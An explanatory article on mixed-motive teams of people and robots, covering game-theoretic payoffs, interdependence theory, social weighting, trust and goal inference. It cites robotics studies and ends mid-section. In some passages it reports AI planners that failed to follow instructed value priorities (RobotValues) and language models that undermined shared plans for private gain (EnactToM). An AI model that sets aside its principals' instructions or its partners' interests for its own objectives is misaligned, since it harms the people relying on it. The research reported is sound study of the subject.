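# Mixed-motive teams of humans and robots

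## What makes a human-robot team mixed-motive

A mixed-motive team is a group whose members gain from working together but want partly different things. People and robots can form such a team in ordinary places. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) opens with a cleaning robot that enters a kitchen where someone is cooking and asks them to step aside so that it can clean the floor. Suppose the cook likes a clean floor and the robot's designers programmed it to count a spoiled dinner as a bad result. Both then have reason to see both jobs done, but only one job can have the space for the next twenty minutes.

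The cook and the robot count as a team because each one's result depends on what the other does, and both can do better by coordinating. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a survey of the field's definitions, treats this interdependence as central to teamwork and gives the example of a person and a machine pushing a box together. The cook and the robot are less closely interdependent, since one only has to finish before the other starts.

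A robot has a body, physical or simulated. An agent is a software partner without a body, and "machine" covers both. The difference matters because much of the evidence on mixed motives comes from agents, while robots add problems of shared space, physical safety and real-time adjustment (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*).

### Between partnership and opposition

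The term "mixed-motive" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) complained that the field had built its methods on games of pure conflict such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. He treated these games as one extreme and games of pure coordination, such as charades, as the other. In pure coordination, the players win or lose together and only have to understand each other. Almost every real decision involving several people falls between these extremes, according to *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for that year's economics prize. Schelling noticed that English has no good word for this middle relationship. Players with identical interests are partners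 and players with opposed interests are adversaries, but the two sides in a strike are some of each. He settled on "mixed-motive", and explained that the mixture is in the relationship between the players, each of whom may know perfectly well what they want.

In his illustration, Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains, and each chooses a station to get off at without communicating with the other. If Moriarty wins by getting off where Holmes does and Holmes wins by avoiding him, the game is pure conflict. If both win by meeting, no matter at which station, it is pure coordination. If both win by meeting but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty wins more at another, the game is mixed-motive.

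Schelling also gave a test for any two-person case, based on payoffs, which are numbers for how good an outcome is for one member by that member's own goals. In a mixed game, the players rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way and at least one pair in opposite ways. In the kitchen example, with invented payoffs, the cook gets 3 and the robot 2 if the meal comes first, and the cook gets 2 and the robot 3 if the cleaning comes first. If neither gives way, dinner burns, the floor stays dirty and both get 0. This game is mixed because both prefer either order to a standoff, but the cook prefers to have the meal first and the robot prefers to have the cleaning first.

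Whether a team is mixed-motive depends on the moves available to its members as well as on the task. Schelling observed that even a game of pure common interest becomes mixed-motive if a partner can threaten to spoil the result unless someone pays them.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no member gains by changing their own choice alone. The kitchen has two equilibria. In one, the cook carries on and the robot waits, because the robot would do worse by forcing a standoff and the cook has no reason to leave. In the other, the roles are reversed. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues argue in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* that research on learning systems has mostly overlooked such cases. The usual test settings have a single cooperative outcome that everyone can accept, whereas real settings may have several, with members preferring different ones. The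 cook and robot can therefore both be trying to cooperate and still collide.

In a social dilemma, members are tempted to stop cooperating because each does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. The roboticist Suresh Kumaar Jayaraman built an online game of this kind for his project *Team cooperation dynamics in mixed-motive teams*. Players choose between actions that earn them more but drain a shared resource, and actions that help the team but earn them less.

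Trust means willingness to depend on a partner despite the risk of being let down. When partners have only common interests, the main risk is that one will make a mistake, but a partner with mixed motives may also have a reason to let the other down. In Jayaraman's game, trust fluctuated more in teams whose members began with different strategies. Where the mismatch lasted, even the cooperative players ended up with low trust ratings.

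### Where a robot's objective comes from

A robot's "motive" means the objective its behaviour pursues, which someone or something has to supply. The simplest source is an assigned task. Babel and colleagues ask if the cook's answer would depend on who gave the cleaning order, and there is good reason to think it should. A cook who gave the order has an earlier wish that conflicts with a present one, and can cancel the order. If a flatmate gave it, the conflict is between two people, and the robot is acting for the flatmate. *COMMET* (2025), a system for household robots, includes a related type of conflict, in which the robot is busy with one task when another person tries to command it.

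Outside the home, a robot often pursues its operator's objective. Babel and colleagues also consider a cleaning robot in a train station, where people block its way. The passengers did not request the robot and cannot reschedule it. But they benefit from a clean station, and the operator benefits from having passengers, so the situation is mixed-motive even though the two sides may never meet.

Training can also give a robot an objective, possibly one that nobody chose deliberately. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take in images and text and which roboticists use as planners, on 8,707 computer-generated household scenes. Each scene had several possible actions that favoured different human values. In one, a robot has been told to sort the contents of a storage area into bins for donation or disposal, and the owner has stopped over a box of mementos.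 Without instructions about which value to put first, the models tended to favour safety and accommodating people's routines, and they under-selected actions that protected privacy. When told to put first a value that ran against these tendencies, they chose wrongly about 80% of the time on average. Part of the reason was that the models often could not work out which action served the value, so the figure overstates how strongly the learned preferences resist instruction. The models also chose from written options and did not control a robot. Still, an owner who instructs such a planner cannot assume that the instruction is now its whole objective.

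### The objection that a robot is a tool

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling machines teammates. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for human-AI collaboration, describes his argument that an AI system is a "supertool" and that the teammate metaphor is inaccurate and harmful, because it blurs who is responsible and leads designers to imitate human sociability. On this view, the kitchen robot has settings and no motives, and the cook should be able to switch it off.

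A robot can meet Schelling's test without feeling anything. The test requires that each side have a ranking of outcomes and that the result depend on what both sides do. A cleaning robot that keeps returning to the patch of floor under the cook's feet pursues an objective in the sense that it adjusts its behaviour to get the floor clean. The cook has to respond by moving, waiting or switching it off.

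The objection is strongest where the person has full control. If the cook owns the robot and can cancel its task without losing anything, the robot's ranking of outcomes constrains nobody, and the word "motive" adds little. A passenger in the station can't cancel the task of a robot in the way. That robot is also only a tool, but it belongs to someone else, and the passenger has to deal with what the owner wants.

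RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?* reports that ten researchers argued at the BritCHI conference in November 2026 that what a system does, what role it should have and how people experience it are separate questions. Calling a team mixed-motive describes what the robot does, so one can accept the description and still agree with Shneiderman that people must answer for every objective a robot pursues.

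### Other kinds of disagreement

People and robots also get in each other's way when their goals do not clash, and robotics papers tend to call both situations "conflict." In *Conflict Detection and Resolution in Table Top Scenarios for Human-Robot Interaction*, Singh and Richter (2019) use the word for a failure of understanding, in which the robot cannot find the object a person means or finds several that fit the description. One type of conflict in *COMMET* is that the object the robot went to handle is missing. Another, in which a person occupies the space the robot needs, is the kitchen case.

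Differences in skill and knowledge can look even more like a clash of wills. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024) deals with a person and a robot who have unequal abilities and who each know only part of their surroundings. The robot may take control, and the person may accept this or resist. They can struggle over control while wanting exactly the same result. ("Mixed-initiative" refers to who takes the lead and has nothing to do with mixed motives.)

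One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine that the human and the robot have the same knowledge and abilities. Misunderstandings and disagreements over who sees better would disappear, but the cook and the robot would still both need the floor. Nobody can run this check in a real encounter, so a person whose robot has overruled them may not know whether it has better information or a different aim.

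Disagreement over how to weigh a shared goal is a borderline case. In the scenario of *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a soldier and a robot search a town for threats, site by site, aiming to finish quickly and keep the soldier healthy. At each site, the robot recommends whether to send in a second, armoured robot first, which protects the soldier but takes time. A soldier who cares more about speed and a robot that gives more weight to health will disagree even with identical information. By Schelling's test this is a mixed-motive situation, since both prefer fast and unhurt to slow and injured but disagree about the trade between time and risk. The conflict is easier to resolve than the one in the kitchen, because nobody else's interests depend on the robot's weights, so its designers can match them to the soldier's. The kitchen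 robot cleans on a flatmate's orders and cannot adopt the cook's priorities without failing the flatmate.

Real conflicts of goals also vary in how firmly each side holds its goal. *Robots Taking Initiative in Collaborative Object Manipulation* (2023), which draws lessons for robots from people moving objects together, distinguishes "hard" goals from "soft" ones. A hard goal prevails over a soft one. Two incompatible soft goals lead to a longer conflict, and a conflict between two hard goals may never be settled, because both partners can refuse to compromise.

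### Teams defined by shared goals

Most research on human-machine teams starts from a definition with no obvious place for mixed motives. Kargarnovin and colleagues, who reviewed 104 studies, describe human-AI teaming as collaborative work towards shared goals. For their review, *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) selected 133 papers from about 6,000 search results, and required that people work with fairly autonomous partners towards a common aim. That requirement could easily exclude studies of partners with conflicting goals. Such a review's findings about trust or team roles may therefore not apply to teams whose members disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

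Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, question the definition by asking what it means to share a goal with an AI system, and whether to look for the common goal at the level of the task or of the team. In the kitchen, the answer depends on the level, because the cook and the robot share a goal over the whole evening but not over the next twenty minutes. The same team can therefore fit both the usual definition and the mixed-motive one.

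Human teams have always had mixed motives. In *The Effects of Extra-Team Goal Disclosure on Team Performance, Viability, and Satisfaction*, Sackett and Fitzsimons (2021) put 202 students into 65 teams to think up mobile apps for first-year students. In some teams, a member who was secretly working for the researchers mentioned a personal goal, such as getting a summer job in the lab. Disclosing such goals improved the teams' performance and satisfaction, apparently because the others saw her as more committed. But every goal she disclosed gave her a reason to try hard, and she told the team so. The experiment is good evidence that personal goals need not hurt a team, but it did not test what happens when a member admits to wanting something that would.

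*Supportive Actions for Manipulation in Human-Robot Coworker Teams* (2020) notes that earlier work on handling objects near people treated the person either as an obstacle to avoid or as a leader to assist. The paper instead gives the person and the robot separate goals, and examines whether the robot should help the person when doing so does not advance the robot's own task.

Partly conflicting goals also change what a team member has to decide. *EnactToM* (2026) tested language models as simulated robots, with no people involved. In the cooperative tasks, teams mostly failed because a useful fact never reached the partner who needed it. When the models also had private objectives, they had to judge whether to share a fact. Some revealed their objectives so early that partners could block them, and others damaged the common plan for private gain. Scores on the hard tasks were low with or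 without private objectives, and adding them did not always lower scores. Three of the seven models did worse with private objectives, but Kimi-K2.5 scored 9.3% with them and 3.0% without.

Jayaraman (2023) traced mixed-motive situations to differences in goals, incentives and ways of making decisions, in the call for the *AAAI Fall Symposium on "Agent teaming in Mixed-Motive Situations"*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held the symposium in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2023. The call used "agent" more broadly than is usual, for people as well as for goal-directed machines with or without bodies. It listed judging a partner's intentions and judging their proficiency as separate topics, and it invited work on hiding information from adversaries while sharing it with allies. Colter, Laird and colleagues, in the association's report, describe participants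 from robotics, AI and the study of organisations. On the last day, Marc Steinberg of the US Office of Naval Research led a discussion of what the field still lacked, and participants talked about how to model people who have mixed motives, set up experiments on such teams, and measure a mixed-motive situation.

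## How payoffs describe partly conflicting goals

Suppose a warehouse worker and a contractor's robot fill orders from the same shelves, and the worker and the contractor are each paid by the order. The worker and the robot can each either help restock the shelves or only pick goods from them. If both help, each fills 30 orders in a shift. If neither helps, the shelves run low and each fills 17. If only one helps, the helper spends the whole shift restocking and fills no orders, while the other fills 37.

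A payoff matrix shows such a situation as a table, with a row for each of one member's options, a column for each of the other's, and both members' payoffs in every cell. In the matrix below, "cooperate" means helping to restock, "defect" means only picking, and the worker's payoff comes first.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Worker defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

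The warehouse is fictional, but *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment that used these payoffs and had people play repeatedly against a software agent.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma, the two-person form of a social dilemma. Game theorists write T for the payoff from defecting alone (37), R for mutual cooperation (30), P for mutual defection (17) and S for cooperating alone (0). A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S. The worker fills more orders by defecting, whether the robot helps (37 instead of 30) or doesn't (17 instead of 0). The same is true for the robot, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection. The game has mixed motives in Schelling's sense, since both members prefer 30 each to 17 each but disagree about who should restock alone.

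### Who controls a payoff

The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed interdependence theory to explain relationships between people. They used the same kind of matrix to work out who controls each member's results. Their method expresses each of a member's payoffs as an average plus or minus three effects. The worker's average over the four cells is 21. She averages 27 when she defects and 15 when she cooperates, so her own choice raises or lowers her payoff by 6. She averages 33.5 when the robot cooperates and 8.5 when it defects, so its choice raises or lowers her payoff by 12.5. She averages 23.5 when the two choices match and 18.5 when they differ, a joint effect of plus or minus 2.5.

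| Worker's situation | Average | Own choice | Partner's choice | Joint effect | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 21 | −6 | +12.5 | +2.5 | 30 |
| She defects alone | 21 | +6 | +12.5 | −2.5 | 37 |
| Both defect | 21 | +6 | −12.5 | +2.5 | 17 |
| She cooperates alone | 21 | −6 | −12.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

The robot's payoffs split in the same way, so a member that defects raises its own average by 12 orders and lowers its partner's by 25.

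Across the four cells, the worker's and the robot's payoffs correlate at about −0.72. (The products of their deviations from the mean of 21 sum to −575, and each member's squared deviations sum to 794.) By this measure they look almost like opponents, even though they each gain 13 orders by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The correlation is negative because of the two cells in which one exploits the other.

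The game theorist Anatol Rapoport proposed a measure that takes this common gain into account. His cooperation index, (R − P)/(T − S), is the gain from mutual cooperation divided by the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a partner and for being exploited. In the warehouse it is 13/37, or about 0.35. The split payoffs give the same number, (12.5 − 6)/(12.5 + 6), so the index rises as the partner's choice matters more relative to one's own.

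People cooperate more with other people when the index is high. *Human–Robot Cooperation in Economic Games* (Hsieh, Chaudhury and Cross, 2023) tested whether this also holds with a palm-sized robot called Cozmo. Seventy people played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with an index of either 0.6 or 0.2. In the first round, 80% cooperated in the high-index game and 57% in the low-index game, but the researchers examined this difference only after noticing it in the data. Over all rounds the rates were 40% and 34%, a difference that could be chance. Cozmo cooperated in a random half of the rounds, and people tended to copy its previous choice, so their experience of the robot may have outweighed the incentives. The index seems more useful for predicting a person's first move than their later ones.

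### An algorithm for analysing a situation

In *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, Wagner and Arkin (2008) turned payoff splitting into an algorithm that a robot uses to choose its action. The robot starts with a completed matrix of both members' payoffs, splits the payoffs as described above, and calculates four numbers.

Interdependence is the share of the variation in the robot's payoffs that comes from the partner's choice or from the joint effect. In the warehouse this is (12.5² + 2.5²)/(6² + 12.5² + 2.5²), or about 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correspondence runs from −1 for opposed payoffs to +1 for shared ones. When both members' payoffs vary equally, it is the ordinary correlation between them, which is −0.72 in the warehouse. The two remaining numbers describe whether the members need to trade favours or coordinate their actions, and which member depends more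 on the other, but the robot does not use them in its decision.

If interdependence is below 0.75, the robot takes the action that can earn it most. If interdependence is higher and correspondence is positive, it adds the partner's payoffs to its own and aims for the largest sum. If interdependence is higher but correspondence is zero or negative, it takes the action with the best worst case. The last rule applies to the warehouse robot, whose interdependence is 0.82 and correspondence is −0.72. At worst, it ends up with 0 orders if it restocks and 17 if it doesn't, so it defects.

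That answer is correct for a single encounter with a selfish partner, which is what Wagner and Arkin assumed. They generated 1,000 random matrices for each of the three cases, tried nine decision rules on them, and kept the rule that earned a simulated robot the most against a partner who always pursued its own highest payoff. The procedure didn't account for a worker who would help tomorrow if the robot helped today. For conflicting payoffs, the winning rule, which looked at worst cases, earned only slightly more on average than pursuing the highest payoff (14.79 versus 14.27, with overlapping confidence intervals).

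Wagner and Arkin first tested the algorithm in a simulated chemical spill. An autonomous robot and a person operating a second robot could each clean up hazards or rescue victims. The autonomous robot earned more from cleaning and the person from rescuing. In one version they could work separately, and in the other they earned something only if both chose the same task, for example because victims needed cleaning before anyone could move them. Wagner played the person and always chose the task with his own highest payoff. Each condition had 30 trials. The algorithm made no difference when the two could work separately. When they depended on each other, the team rescued 18 victims if the autonomous robot used the algorithm and 8 if it only pursued its own highest payoff. The team cleaned up 4 hazards in both cases.

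Even with the algorithm, 8 of the 30 trials produced nothing, apparently because the robot chooses the task with the higher total payoff without knowing which task the person will choose. Cleaning together gives the robot a payoff equal to the number of hazards and the person half that. Rescuing together gives the person a payoff equal to the number of victims and the robot half that. With 4 hazards and 5 victims, rescuing has the higher total (7.5 against 6), so the robot joins the person's preferred task. With 5 hazards and 4 victims, cleaning has the higher total, so the robot goes to clean while the person goes to rescue, and both get nothing.

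A second experiment, simulated with a software partner over 100 runs of 1,000 random matrices, supported the same conclusion. The algorithm, which analyses the situation, earned the robot 14,330 points per run. Four fixed rules earned between 12,035 and 13,891, so the algorithm beat the best of them by 439 points. A robot that knew its partner's choices in advance would have earned 15,464, which is 1,134 more than the algorithm.

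### Counting the partner's payoff

A robot that adds up both members' payoffs counts the person's as fully as its own. A designer can also have the robot give the person's payoff some weight, but less than its own. A member with social weight w pursues its own payoff plus w times its partner's. Psychologists study the same thing in people as "social value orientation". *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes it with one weight on a player's own reward and another on the rewards of others.

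*Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026) gives a setting of this kind to a virtual robot that approaches people to hand out objects. In simulations where the person did not want the encounter, the robot broke off its approach sooner at higher settings, and the person swerved further to avoid it at lower settings. When both wanted the encounter, the setting made no difference to their paths.

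In the warehouse, the effect of the weight depends on what the partner does. Suppose the worker and the robot both have weight w. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 30 + 30w and defecting is worth 37, because the partner then gets 0. Cooperation is the best reply once w reaches 7/30, or about 0.23. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 37w and defecting is worth 17 + 17w, so cooperation is the best reply only once w reaches 17/20, or 0.85.

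Between these values, each member does better by cooperating if the other cooperates and by defecting if the other defects. At w = 0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 45, defecting alone 37, mutual defection 25.5 and cooperating alone 18.5. The dilemma has become a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but mutual defection still is too.

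A partly considerate robot therefore still has a coordination problem. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) makes the general point that altruistic preferences can create coordination problems where selfish players would have none. In the warehouse, the coordination problem is an improvement, because two selfish members had only the bad equilibrium. But the robot should now restock only if it thinks the worker's chance of helping is at least (17 − 20w)/(10 + 10w). That is about 85% at a weight of 0.3, 47% at 0.5 and 6% at 0.8.

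Designers also control only the robot's weight. A worker who cares only about her own orders defects whatever the robot does. A robot with a weight of 0.5 that expects this will defect too, and both get 17 orders again. A robot with a weight above 0.85 will restock regardless, which gives the worker 37 orders and the contractor none. That is a good result by the robot's objective, but the contractor may disagree and lower the weight.

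Another option is to change the task. The sociologist Heckathorn (1996) showed that a prisoner's dilemma can turn into an assurance game, another name for the stag hunt, when joint effort brings sharply increasing returns. If the warehouse paid each member a bonus worth 8 orders for keeping the shelves full together, mutual cooperation would be worth 38, more than the 37 from defecting alone. A bonus has the advantage of changing the worker's incentives along with the robot's.

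People may weigh a robot's payoff differently from another person's. Hsieh and colleagues measured participants' social value orientation towards other people before the games with Cozmo, and found no clear relationship between it and how often participants cooperated with the robot. With 70 participants, they could have missed a modest relationship.

### Four common games

According to Molho and Balliet's *Navigating Interdependent Social Situations*, there are 78 different games for two players with two options each if only the order of the payoffs matters. Four of the best-known mixed-motive games pose quite different problems for a robot and its partner.

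In the prisoner's dilemma, as in the warehouse, the main problem is the temptation to defect on a reliable partner. A worker who is certain that the robot will restock still gains 7 orders by leaving the job to it, so reassuring her about the robot's intentions will not help.

In the stag hunt, players may fail to cooperate because each fears that the other won't. Wagner and Arkin mention a victim who is too heavy for one rescuer to lift. Suppose that a person and a robot would each earn 5 by lifting the victim together, that either can earn 2 by clearing rubble alone, and that a rescuer who waits beside the victim for help that never comes earns 0. Once both are beside the victim, neither gains by leaving, but each may keep clearing rubble because it doubts that the other will come. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) likewise attributes defection in the stag hunt to fear alone and defection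 in the prisoner's dilemma to both fear and greed.

People also seem to cooperate for different reasons in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation* (Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos, 2019) reports a stag hunt experiment with 436 people, in which those who cooperated mostly wanted the best total result. Earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma had traced cooperation mainly to a wish to do the right thing. If the finding carries over to machine partners, a robot in a stag hunt would do better to point out what the team could gain than to appeal to fairness.

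In the game of chicken, each side wants to keep going while the other gives way. The worst outcome is that neither gives way, which leads to deadlock or, in traffic, a collision. A pedestrian and an autonomous vehicle face this situation at a crossing without signals. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes a version called sequential chicken, in which each side chooses whether to slow down or continue as they approach each other. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) tested this model with a physical vehicle under controlled conditions and found that people's yielding followed the S-shaped curve it predicts.

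Chicken is easier to settle when the two sides differ in a way both can recognise. In a model of encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) sets the collision penalty at 150 for the pedestrian and 100 for the vehicle. This makes the vehicle somewhat more assertive and the pedestrian more careful. A designer can therefore decide a lot by choosing these numbers, since a vehicle that loses less in a crash goes first more often.

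In a battle of the sexes, the members want to do the same thing but disagree about what it should be. The game is named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. The chemical spill with 5 hazards and 4 victims is an example when nobody can work alone. If they clean together, the robot gets 5 and the person gets 2.5. If they rescue together, the robot gets 2 and the person gets 4. If they split up, both get nothing. Both gain from an agreement and neither gains by breaking it, but agreeing to clean favours the robot and agreeing to rescue favours the person.

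Molho and Balliet report that people cooperate least when they see a situation as a prisoner's dilemma, more when they see it as chicken, and still more when they see it as a stag hunt. A robot that mistakes one game for another may choose a remedy that does harm. For instance, a robot can settle a game of chicken by announcing that it will not give way, but in the lifting example the same announcement would only confirm the person's doubts about finding help.

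### Predicting trust from payoffs

*Committing to interdependence* (Razin and Feigh, 2021) tested whether measures from interdependence theory predict when people trust. It defines a choice as involving trust if trusting a reliable partner gives a higher payoff than not trusting, and trusting an unreliable partner gives a lower one. The selfish warehouse worker does not face such a choice, because her payoff is highest when she defects on a reliable robot. She does face one if her social weight is between 7/30 and 0.85, because the game is then a stag hunt.

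Razin and Feigh give the example of a driver who can rely on an autonomous car or take the wheel. Relying on the car has a payoff of 50 if it drives well and −100 if it fails. The payoff for taking the wheel is −50 if the driver crashes when the car would have been fine, and 30 if the car would have failed. Razin and Feigh adapted a trust index from the psychologist John Gottman's research on couples. It divides the effect of the driver's own choice to trust by twice the effect of the car's reliability, then adds one half. An index above one half means that trusting would be better on average than taking the wheel even if the car were equally likely to drive well or fail. In this example, the effect of the driver's choice is negative and the index is 0.29, so trusting is the better choice only if the car is sufficiently more likely to drive well than to fail.

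For their first test, Razin and Feigh took data from a research competition in which 116 students had played 240 games in pairs for money. They kept the 106 games that fit their definition. The trust index, together with what the other player stood to gain by proving reliable, was a better predictor of how often people trusted than measures based on fairness or equality. Self-interest alone accounted for 97.6% of the variation in how often players honoured the trust they received, so the measures added little there.

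Only people took part in those games. In the second test, 60 people each read eight of 34 scenarios online, half about trusting another person and half about trusting a machine, such as a dating app or a robot giving directions during a fire. Each scenario came with a payoff table. The two best models reproduced 92% and 100% of the decisions using only the interdependence measures. A flexible model can reach such figures by memorising the cases it has seen, and errors were much higher on new decisions. They were still lower than for the strategies from game theory, most of which did little better than chance. A simpler model got about 70% of the decisions right using three of the measures, starting with what the person stood to gain from coordinating.

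The results were much the same for human and machine partners, but the participants met no robot, and most said they had paid more attention to the table than to the story. They may just have read two similar tables in a similar way. The study is better evidence about how people respond to payoffs given to them in writing than about how they respond to machines.

### Where the payoffs come from

In practice, a robot and its partner each have to work out the payoff table for themselves, and their tables may differ. Molho and Balliet describe a survey of Israeli voters about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. In it, 75% of those who had voted for right-wing parties and 4% of left-wing voters saw the conflict as a game of chicken, while 18% of right-wing voters and 58% of left-wing voters saw it as a stag hunt. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*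 (2025) treats it as normal that neither the robot nor the person knows what the other values.

Wagner's *Creating and Using Matrix Representations of Social Interaction* describes how a robot can learn its partner's payoffs. The robot first assumes that its partner shares its preferences. It predicts what the partner will do, acts, finds out what the partner did and how well that turned out for the partner, and corrects its model. In a demonstration, a physical robot went to look at a disaster victim, discovered that its partner, playing a firefighter, preferred to deal with hazards, and went to the hazard the next time.

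Simulations over 20 encounters were less encouraging for mixed-motive teams. The robot's estimates of the partner's payoffs became fully accurate when those payoffs depended only on the partner's own action. When they also depended on the robot's action, accuracy reached only 63 to 64%. When the partner did something unexpected, the robot assumed that the action's value to the partner didn't depend on what the robot did, which is false in an interdependent team. Wagner found that machine learning could improve the accuracy. The robot also asked the partner how well things had gone, which makes sense with a patient who can say whether an exercise hurts, but a person who wants the robot to give way has a reason to exaggerate.

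Even accurate payoffs may not be comparable between members. Razin and Feigh point out that multiplying all of one member's payoffs by 1,000 doesn't change that member's own choices. But it changes any sum of the two members' payoffs, and so the effect of a social weight. This causes no trouble in the warehouse, because both members count orders. But if a robot counts clean floor tiles and a cook cares about dinner, a weight of 0.5 has no meaning until someone decides how many clean tiles a good dinner is worth.

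Payoffs and weights can also change during the work. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* recalculates each side's social value orientation at every step of an encounter, as an angle between 0° for pure self-interest and 90° for pure altruism. The work itself can also change the game. Suppose the spill starts with 5 hazards and 2 victims, and the two rescuers can only work together. Cleaning is worth 2.5 to the person and rescuing is worth 2, so the person wants to clean, as does the robot, and they have no conflict. Once they have removed two hazards, the game becomes a battle of the sexes, because cleaning is worth only 1.5 to the person, who now wants to rescue, while the robot still prefers to clean by 3 to 1.

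## How a robot infers a person's goal and plans around it

A payoff table describes a single choice, but a person and a robot working together make many, and each choice can change the payoffs of the next. In the chemical spill, removing two hazards was enough to turn agreement into conflict. Roboticists model the whole sequence as a two-player Markov game. The game's state might include the remaining hazards and victims and the positions of the two rescuers. At each step, the person and the robot see the state and act simultaneously. The next state depends only on the current state and the two actions.

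Each player also has a reward function, which gives its payoff at every step. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes the robot's reward as r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R) and the person's as r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H). Here x is the state, u_R and u_H are the robot's and the person's actions, and the parameters θ_R and θ_H represent what each player wants, such as a place to reach or a balance between speed and safety. Each player tries to maximize its total reward over the task. Both rewards depend on both actions, so each player must predict the other's actions to plan well, but it may not know the other's parameters.

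In a mixed-motive game, the robot has its own reward, which can differ from the person's even after the robot has worked out what the person wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies assistance games, where the robot works for the person's objective but doesn't know at first what it is, so any conflict between them ends once the robot finds out.

### Updating beliefs about a goal

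The robot starts with a list of goals the person might have and a probability for each. It predicts what a person with each goal would do in the current state, then watches what the person does. It raises the probability of the goals that made this action likely and lowers the probability of the others. The robot uses the new probabilities to choose its own action, and repeats the process at the next step.

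The robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability it assigns to each of the person's possible goals. It multiplies each goal's old probability by the probability of the observed action under that goal, then divides by the sum of these products over all goals.

Take the spill with 5 hazards and 4 victims again, where neither rescuer can work alone and the robot gets 5 from cleaning and 2 from rescuing. Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to be set on rescuing or on cleaning. She then turns into a corridor that leads to most of the victims and to one hazard. The robot's model gives this action a probability of 0.8 if she means to rescue and 0.3 if she means to clean. The new probability that she means to rescue is

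(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

That observation changes the robot's best action. Before it, the expected payoff was 2.5 for going to the hazards and 1 for going to the victims. Afterwards, the expected payoffs are about 1.36 and 1.45, so the robot follows her to the victims. A second action with the same two likelihoods would raise the probability that the victims are her goal to about 0.88. An action that suited both goals equally would not change it.

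The robot needs a model of how people act to calculate the likelihoods. Dragan assumes that people are approximately rational and that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its reward. An action worth one unit more is then about 2.7 times as likely. Under this assumption, people usually do what serves their goal, but one odd move doesn't rule a goal out.

In an online experiment that Dragan describes, each of 234 people worked with an on-screen robot to visit a set of targets as quickly as possible. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after each target the person reached than when it stuck to its first plan. A robot that used Bayes' rule to predict the person's next target did better still. But the person and the robot had the same goal, so the person had no reason to hide where they were going.

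People also behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them. Dragan compares them to a gymnastics coach, who demonstrates a movement differently from the way an Olympic competitor performs it. In a mixed-motive team, a person might exaggerate for less helpful reasons. A rescuer who knows the robot will follow her can set off for the victims early and conspicuously, even if she would be willing to clean.

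### Why solving the game is not enough

The calculation in the spill treated the rescuer's choice as fixed, but she is watching the robot too. If it heads firmly for the hazards, she may give up on the victims and join it. In principle, the robot could account for this by computing an equilibrium of the whole game and playing its own part. Dragan gives several reasons this fails in practice. The computation is intractable, and people don't make everyday decisions by solving games. When the rewards differ, the game also has many equilibria, and the robot can't tell which one the person has in mind.

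Leader-follower planning simplifies the problem by assuming that one player, the leader, commits to a plan first and the other, the follower, chooses the best reply. In Dragan's work on autonomous cars, the car leads. It calculates a human driver's best response to each plan it could carry out, and picks the plan whose response gives the car the highest reward. It takes the first action of that plan, sees what the driver does and plans again. The car sometimes merged in front of drivers who could slow down for it. At a crossing where it earned more reward if the person went first, it began to back up, which made it safer for them to go. In a driving simulator with real people, it earned significantly more reward than a car that treated them as obstacles.

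In the kitchen, the robot and the cook each do best by going first. A robot that assumes the cook will follow drives in and expects the cook to step aside. If the cook assumes the same about the robot, they end up in a standoff. Even when the person gives way, planners of this type can make the leader too aggressive, as Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) note in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*.

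### Inferring which equilibrium a person is playing

Peters and colleagues designed a robot that infers which equilibrium the people around it are already heading for and chooses its own actions to match. They simulated players crossing a shared space to reach their own destinations. With two players, they found two equilibria, which differ in who goes first. With three, they found eight. Everyone circles clockwise in one and anticlockwise in another, and in the other six the players pass through the middle one after another, in a different order each time.

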